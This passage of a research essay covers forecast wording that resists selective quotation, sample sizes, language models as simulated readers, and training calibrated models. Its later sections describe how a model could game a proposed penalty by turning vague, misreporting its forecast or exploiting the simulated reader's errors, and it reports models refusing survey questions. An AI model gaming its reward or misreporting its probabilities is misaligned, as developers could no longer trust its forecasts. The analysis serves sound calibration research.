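or about 2,000 people across the four groups. The answer would still be rough. An estimated cut of 5 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5.

Detecting a 10-point difference between owners and buyers takes only about 125 people in total. Detecting that a format cuts this difference in half takes sixteen times as many, because that is an interaction effect: the format changes the effect of the stake. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Estimating an interaction means comparing four quarters of the sample instead of two halves, which doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the original difference, it is a quarter as large relative to the standard error, and the required sample grows with the square of that factor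 of four. Detecting a format that removed the whole difference would take only four times as many people as detecting the difference itself.

With 125 people, the company would have about a 10% chance of a statistically significant result. Even a significant result would be misleading. With a standard error of about 7 points, an estimate would have to reach 14 points to be significant, which is more than the whole gap.

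The figure of 502 also depends on guesses about the standard deviation and the starting gap. With a standard deviation of 30 points, each group would need about 1,130 people. If the stakes were so weak that the gap started at 4 points, detecting a cut to 2 would require more than 3,100 people per group.

Some design choices reduce the number of participants needed. If people's first and second estimates have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first reduces the number to about 256 per group. Asking each person about 12 forecasts, as Mayraz did with charts, would reduce it to about 134 even without that adjustment, if each person's answers had a correlation of 0.2 with one another. But people may stick to their first estimate once they have written it down, and by the twelfth forecast they have probably worked out what the experiment is about.

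If the company only wants the format's average effect, it can pay half of each group for accuracy without recruiting more people. The same 2,000 people are also enough to test whether payment cuts the gap by 5 points. Testing whether the format's effect is 5 points larger with payment than without it would take about 8,000 people.

### What earlier studies were large enough to show

By this standard, several earlier studies had enough people to measure average understanding but too few to measure a change in the gap between readers who want different outcomes. Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting probability words on 924 people, or about 231 per format, which was enough to show that numbers in brackets improved understanding. But if half of each group had wanted one outcome and half the other, a comparison of two formats could have reliably detected only a cut in the gap of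 at least about 10 points, again assuming a standard deviation of 20.

In a study of 385 listeners, Kause and colleagues found no sign that "as much as" affected Democrats more than Republicans. With equal numbers from each party and a true difference half the size of the phrase's average effect, the study would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting that difference, so the result is weak evidence about whether the phrase's effect depends on party.

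The icon-array experiment by Strueder and colleagues addressed a simpler question, whether stating the chances for one's own baby reduced optimism. With 399 women split about evenly between the two questions, it could reliably detect a reduction of 5 or 6 points, assuming the same spread, but could easily have missed a smaller one. All the women also hoped for the same outcome, so the experiment measured optimism and not a reading gap.

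The two experiments by Gustafsson and colleagues come closer, with about 1,000 people in each. Participants saw the problem twice, so each person's first answer served as a comparison for the second, which makes the experiments more sensitive than you would expect from their size. But neither experiment randomly assigned people to one aid or the other, so the evidence that percentages in the table worked better than a written explanation depends on comparing the two experiments.

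Researchers can also misread a small study as showing an interaction. The statistics blog Data Colada warns that researchers often infer an interaction because one difference is statistically significant and another isn't. Suppose an experiment with 50 people per group finds that owners and buyers differ by 10 points after reading a range and by 6 points after seeing a dotplot. Each difference has a standard error of 4, so only the first is significant. The improvement is just 4 points, with a standard error of 5.7, and could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the dotplot reduced the bias, let alone removed it.

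### Language models as readers

A developer who can't afford 2,000 participants could ask language models to play owners and buyers. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (January 2026), Pate, He and colleagues tested whether models respond to motivation as people do. They gave ten models the texts and questions from four political studies published between 2013 and 2016, which had 8,558 participants in total. They called the models "base" because they hadn't told them to play a particular kind of person.

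One of the studies concerned a US energy law. Some participants expected to have to justify their party loyalty (a directional goal), and others their opinion of the law (an accuracy goal). The directional goal moved people towards their party's position, while the accuracy goal made no difference compared with no goal.

The models didn't reproduce such patterns. Pate and colleagues ranked the versions of each study by how much support they produced or how much they changed it. They then compared the models' rankings with people's using Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are on a scale from −1 to 1. The highest score was 0.53, from GPT-4o mini on the energy study, and the same model scored −0.26 on another study.

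Many models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't give enough in any of them. For several models, the rate of missing answers depended on the information in the prompt. That would be a serious problem in a test of formats. If a model answered after seeing a range but refused after seeing an alarming scenario, the two sets of answers wouldn't be comparable.

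Pate and colleagues then asked some models to explain their reasoning and, in one study, gave some of them demographic profiles to imitate. Neither change produced the human pattern. Pate and colleagues cite other work, including a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues, in which models with assigned personas did show human-like motivated reasoning. That finding doesn't help a developer much, because a model told to act as a hopeful owner may exaggerate or understate what owners do, and only an experiment on people could show which.

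The January result is provisional. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may do better. The human averages also contain sampling error, so even a perfect imitation wouldn't score 1. The four studies were about opinions on policies, and none measured what probability people took from a forecast.

Matching the results of old experiments wouldn't show that a model can reliably replace human readers either, because its training data may include those results. A fairer test would be to record the model's predictions for several new format experiments before anyone has seen the human results. Until models pass such a test, adding more simulated readers won't help. Five hundred simulated owners could produce a standard error as small as 500 real ones would, but that error would reflect uncertainty about the model's answers rather than about what owners believe.

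### Language models as searchers

Models are much better suited to finding misleading excerpts, because the task doesn't require them to have or imitate wishes. A 60-word forecast contains 1,830 unbroken runs of words. Software can list them all, and a model can pick out those that would make a fall seem most or least likely. The model can do the same with crops of a chart, or with pairs of sentences that mislead when placed side by side.

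People then test the model's choices, which are the ten worst excerpts for each side. If 50 readers with no stake see each excerpt, and each reader sees only one, the test needs 1,000 readers, and each excerpt's average has a standard error of about 3 points. The experimenters should retest the worst excerpt on new readers, because the most extreme of 20 results is probably extreme partly by chance.

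In this role, a model's mistakes matter less. If it picks a harmless excerpt, the experimenters waste 50 readers, but if the excerpt misleads people, they have found a real weakness, however the model came to choose it. But if the model finds nothing, the format may still be unsafe, because the model could have missed an excerpt that a motivated person would notice. The quotation task still needs human owners and buyers, so a developer can use the search to discard weak drafts before running the full experiment.

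## How a model could be trained to write such forecasts

A developer who can find the most misleading excerpts in a forecast could also train a model to stop writing them. Developers already do part of this training when they train models to give better probabilities, and researchers have begun to train how models express confidence in words.

### Training the probability

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its better attempts more likely. To train a forecaster, developers use questions about events that happened too recently for the outcomes to appear in the model's original training data.

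Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used 2,113 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The model received a question and a past date, and had up to ten steps to search the web, read pages and look up data. Software blocked prediction-market sites and removed search results from after that date, while a second model rejected pages that gave away the outcome. The forecaster then submitted a probability *p* and earned a reward of

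1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is one minus the Brier score, so over many questions the model earns most by reporting the probability that its evidence supports.

Training reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, at about a twentieth of the cost. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues chose ones that the market had not settled and hid the market price. The questions were also about events 7 to 90 days ahead, so the results don't show how well calibrated a year-ahead forecast of house prices would be.

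Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to forecast each event from several earlier dates, since one outcome can be used to score every forecast made before it. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a version of the score that adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers and so runs from 0 to 2. To find the source of the gain, they gave the original and trained models the same sets of articles. The trained model's better use of the same articles improved scores by about 0.06, while the articles it had found improved them by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

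### A step that makes forecasts too extreme

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a common step in reinforcement learning, can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. The model usually attempts each question several times, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The standard version of GRPO, a popular algorithm, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

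Suppose the true chance of a fall in house prices is 35%, and the model's three attempts at a forecast are 25%, 35% and 45%. The table shows how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. Training makes the model more likely to repeat an attempt with a positive figure.

| Attempt | If prices don't fall | If prices fall | Average over many such questions | Average with the division |
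|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.067 | −0.133 | −0.003 | +0.32 |
| 35% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.10 |
| 45% | −0.073 | +0.127 | −0.003 | −0.41 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes 25% the answer that gains the most on average, whereas only the correct answer gains without the division. The three rewards differ more when prices fall, so the division shrinks them more in that case and weakens the penalty for underestimating the risk.

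The error then compounds. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for large groups that gives a model whose attempts lie close to 35% an effective target of about 22%. Once its answers reach 22%, the target drops to 14%, and then to 8%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this pattern in experiments. With simulated data, the standard algorithm pushed forecasts to 1%, the lowest available probability, when the true probability was below 50%, and to 99% when it was above. When a language model was trained to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

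The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% hardly changed (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem. Owners could then quote a tiny chance of a fall without cherry-picking. Ye and colleagues fixed the problem by leaving out the division. They show that, with more than two possible answers, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one answer to another.

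### Training the wording

A reward based only on the final number can change how a model writes, but it doesn't favour a balanced rationale over a slanted one that ends in the same number. Research on forecasting systems has also mostly focused on the number, and the survey by Xu and colleagues excludes commentary without a scorable forecast. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to score the text by rewarding a model for the accuracy of the forecasts that readers make from it.

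The method has two stages. In the first, the model writes many answers to the same request, and another model summarises them, giving each claim a confidence equal to the share of answers that contain it. If 90% of the answers name the same band, the summary names that band with 90% confidence. The first model then learns to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, it writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer, which is another proper scoring rule.

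Hiring people to read every paragraph would be slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained language models to stand in for the readers. One model lists the answers that a paragraph mentions, and another gives each answer a probability. In the final tests, human readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be correct, and their accuracy was as good or better. However, the readers were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, which owners and buyers would not do.

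Later researchers have mostly studied how confident a model says it is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers and finds that most methods simply prompt a model for its confidence, and most express it only in numbers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies proper scoring rules to the model's stated confidence, replacing a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right.

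A model's words can also fail to match its internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate how certain each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek model solved 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 6% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Its reasoning sounded fairly certain on both, with average ratings of 0.83 and 0.68. Prompts that help other models express their confidence mostly failed to help the reasoning models tested. The size of the mismatch is uncertain, because three ways of estimating internal confidence often disagreed.

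Sarfati and colleagues found a similar gap in a forecasting model. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right about 70% of the time. When they made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning first, it gave the same answer as it did with reasoning to 67% of the questions, with almost the same confidence. If much of a forecast is fixed before the model starts writing its reasoning, a developer may be able to change how the rationale reads without making the probability less accurate.

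*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a way to calculate a model's confidence from probabilities instead of relying on its wording. The developer reserves two special tokens (units of text), and software measures how likely the model is to produce each one at a fixed place in the answer. If the first has a 7% probability and the second 13%, the confidence is 7 ÷ (7 + 13), or 35%. Training can adjust this figure directly, and software can print it.

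In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They estimated a model's internal confidence from how consistently it repeated a claim when asked the same question again, and rewarded scores close to that estimate. The model also predicted how closely its scores would match the estimate, and training gave extra weight to good answers for which this prediction was accurate. A second model then turned the scores into phrases such as "probably".

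This training improved the match between expressed and internal confidence from 0.60 to 0.84 for a Llama model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for a Qwen model, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 0.61 without this training. But a model's expressed confidence can match its internal confidence even when the internal confidence is inaccurate. The Brier score for Llama's internal confidence improved from 0.33 to 0.26 with this training, but ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a better score of 0.20.

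*LoVeC* (2025) also trains models to put a numerical score on every sentence. These scores don't stop people from misleading others with selective quotation, because they show only how likely each sentence is to be true, and a true sentence can still mislead. "Forced sales rose last month" could deserve a confidence of 99% and still make a fall in house prices seem far more likely than 35%. Because the score is separate from the sentence, software can process it easily, but a buyer can also easily leave it out.

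### A penalty for the worst excerpt

Band and colleagues' reward depends on what readers learn from a whole paragraph, and the scores in *LoVeC* depend on whether each sentence is true. To discourage cherry-picking, training would also need to consider what a sentence suggests about the forecast when someone quotes it alone. The following objective is an untested proposal for doing this:

loss = (*R* − *y*)² + *w* × the largest value of (*r* − *p*)² among the excerpts

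Here *p* is the system's forecast, *R* is the probability a reader takes from the full text, and *r* is the probability a reader takes from a single excerpt. The outcome *y* is again 1 or 0, and the weight *w* sets how much the worst excerpt matters. The model is trained to minimize the loss.

With the largest distance instead of the average, nine harmless sentences can't make up for one misleading one. The excerpts have to be whole sentences, because if they could be any run of words, almost every version would contain "prices fall", and the penalty would not separate good versions from bad ones.

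The table compares two versions of the house-price answer. The first spreads the odds over several sentences, and the second gives both odds in each sentence. The readers' probabilities are invented.

| Version | Sentence | Chance of a fall that readers infer | Squared distance from 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | There is a 35% chance that prices fall. | 35% | 0 |
| Spread out | If interest rates stay high, forced sales could push prices down. | 60% | 0.0625 |
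| Spread out | There is a 65% chance that prices hold steady or rise. | 35% | 0 |
| Spread out | Few homes are for sale, and demand is strong. | 15% | 0.04 |
| Both odds in each | There is a 35% chance that prices fall and a 65% chance that they hold steady or rise. | 35% | 0 |
| Both odds in each | Forced sales are the main threat if interest rates stay high, but with few homes for sale and strong demand, a fall (35%) is less likely than steady or rising prices (65%). | 30% | 0.0025 |

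Suppose people who read either version in full conclude that the probability is 35%. The first part of the loss then averages 0.2275 for both, so a reward like Band and colleagues' would not favour either. With a weight of 1, the total loss is 0.2275 + 0.0625 = 0.29 for the spread-out version and 0.2275 + 0.0025 = 0.23 for the version with both odds in each sentence. Training would therefore favour the second version, which is 11 words longer.

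The second version does less well if people cut sentences at commas. A buyer could quote "Forced sales are the main threat if interest rates stay high", and if readers inferred from this a 55% chance of a fall, the total loss would be 0.2675. Putting the odds at the start of the sentence might help.

The developer also has to fix *p* before training the model to write the text, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by misreporting *p*. In the spread-out version, the most misleading sentences suggest 60% and 15%. If the model changed its forecast from 35% to 37.5%, the midpoint of those two values, the penalty would drop by about 0.012 while the expected Brier score would worsen by only 0.0006. The combined objective is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the forecast. To avoid this problem, one model could produce the probability and a separate model could learn to write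 about it.

If a single model has to do both, the developer should check that training it to write the text hasn't changed its probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) warns that a common kind of training, based on people's preferences between pairs of answers, can cause this problem. It also offers a simple test, describing the same situation in two equivalent ways and subtracting one probability from the other. If the model gave 35% for "prices fall" and 41% for "homes lose value", the difference would be 6 points.

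### How the penalty could go wrong

A model could reduce the penalty by being vague. If it wrote only "House prices are uncertain" and readers inferred a 50% chance of a fall, the loss would be 0.25 + 0.0225 = 0.2725. This is higher than the loss for the version with both odds in each sentence but lower than the loss for the spread-out one. A model that had not yet learned to put both odds in each sentence might therefore become vaguer.

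Afifi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their forecaster, which at first gave no probability for 21% of questions. They set the reward for a missing forecast at 0.55, while an answer of 50% always earned 0.75. By the end of training, the model answered almost every question. A developer could likewise use software to check that the text contains the forecast's number, and give any text without it a fixed loss worse than the loss from an honest 50%.

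That would not stop the model from dropping the rationale. "There is a 35% chance that prices fall" has a loss of only 0.2275, the lowest of all, but gives readers no reasons. To make reasons worth including, the developer could ask the simulated reader more questions, such as how likely a fall is once the central bank has decided whether to cut interest rates. The correct answers in the earlier example were 25% with a cut and 50% without one. A reader who knew only the 35% would add an average of 0.015 to the loss on this question, more than the 0.0025 penalty for the longer version. When calculating the penalty, the developer would then have to compare a sentence about a rate cut with 25%, the correct probability given a cut.

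Repetition is harder to avoid. A ten-sentence rationale with both odds in each sentence would contain 20 percentages, and many people would stop reading it. Band and colleagues print a biography of a racing-car designer in which their trained model expressed its own certainty or doubt in six of the seven sentences. Liu and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to settle on a few stock phrases, because measures of faithful confidence don't penalise repetition, which is one reason they left the phrasing to a second model. But varied phrasing makes a forecast easier to cherry-pick, because "35%", "about a third" and "a real possibility" give people several descriptions to choose from, so shortening the rationale seems better than varying its wording.

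Even if the simulated reader usually interprets text as people do, the model could learn to exploit its mistakes. Training rewards any text that the simulated reader interprets as 35%, even if people would interpret it differently. For example, the simulated reader might take full account of a number in brackets at the end of a long sentence, while people stop reading before they reach it. Band and colleagues limited this problem by penalising the model for moving too far from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. A developer could also ask people from time to time to interpret the model's latest text, and use their answers to retrain the simulated reader.

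Random errors in the simulated reader's estimates would also distort the penalty. Suppose every sentence really suggests 35%, but the reader's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest error would typically be about 5 points for a two-sentence forecast and 9 points for a ten-sentence one, so the longer forecast would get a higher penalty even though none of its sentences was misleading. Averaging several readings of each sentence would reduce these errors.

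The penalty could also lead the model to leave out true and useful information. "If interest rates stay high, forced sales could push prices down" may be the most important thing for a buyer to know, but it has the highest penalty in the table. The model could lower the penalty by adding a counterweight, but deleting the sentence is simpler. A counterweight can also mislead, because "but demand is strong" may make two unequal reasons seem equally important.

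Some slanted excerpts would escape the penalty. "There is a 65% chance that prices hold steady or rise" would incur none because readers can work out the 35% chance of a fall, but it still directs their attention to the outcome that owners prefer. Juanchich and colleagues found that two phrases could suggest similar probabilities but make people think of opposite outcomes. The objective would reduce only cherry-picking that changes the probability people infer.

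### Templates and checks

A company can get some of these benefits without training a model. The simplest method is a template for the main sentence, such as "There is a __% chance that prices fall and a __% chance that they hold steady or rise". Software fills in the numbers, so the sentence always contains both probabilities and the model can't slant it.

Templates work less well for a rationale. Liu and colleagues compared their method with one that trains models on text built from simple sentence templates, and human judges preferred the wording from their method at least 95% of the time for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit with the context. The template-trained model tended to repeat phrases and sentence structures, especially in long answers. Repetition matters less in a single headline sentence, where a familiar layout may help people find the number.

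A company could check each sentence of the rationale before displaying it. A simulated reader would estimate the chance of a fall from that sentence alone, and software would send the sentence back if the estimate differed from the forecast by more than, say, 10 points. In the earlier table, this check would reject the sentences about forced sales and strong demand in the spread-out version and accept every sentence in the other.

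A second model could then rewrite the rejected sentences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rewriting on answers to factual questions. The software estimates how confident an answer should sound, corrects the estimate using past results, and looks up phrases that convey about that much confidence. A language model then works those phrases into the answer. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% without changing the model that wrote the original answer.

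The rewriting also worked much better than telling the original model to hedge. It was less effective when the rewriting model had a target level of confidence but no suggested phrases, so a company should probably supply the exact wording of the odds. Yeh and colleagues measured confidence with three small language models instead of human readers, so the improvement for people could be larger or smaller.

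Checking a finished forecast also takes much less computation than training a model. Afifi and colleagues' training run involved about 16,900 attempts at forecasts. With the worst-excerpt penalty, a run of that size would need a simulated reader to assess every sentence in every attempt. The same amount of reading would check about 16,900 finished forecasts, and the trained model's forecasts would probably still need a final check.

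A checking step relies on the same imperfect reader as the penalty, but it gives the model less opportunity to exploit the reader's mistakes. That advantage shrinks if the software keeps asking for rewrites until one passes, because the version that passes may be one the reader misjudged. A limit of one or two rewrites would help, with a person reviewing any sentence that still fails.

A company could start with the template and the check, and record the sentences that the check rejected. If the check rarely rejected anything, training would improve little. If it rejected most rationales, the company could train the model on pairs of rejected sentences and approved rewrites, which would be simpler than reinforcement learning with the new penalty.
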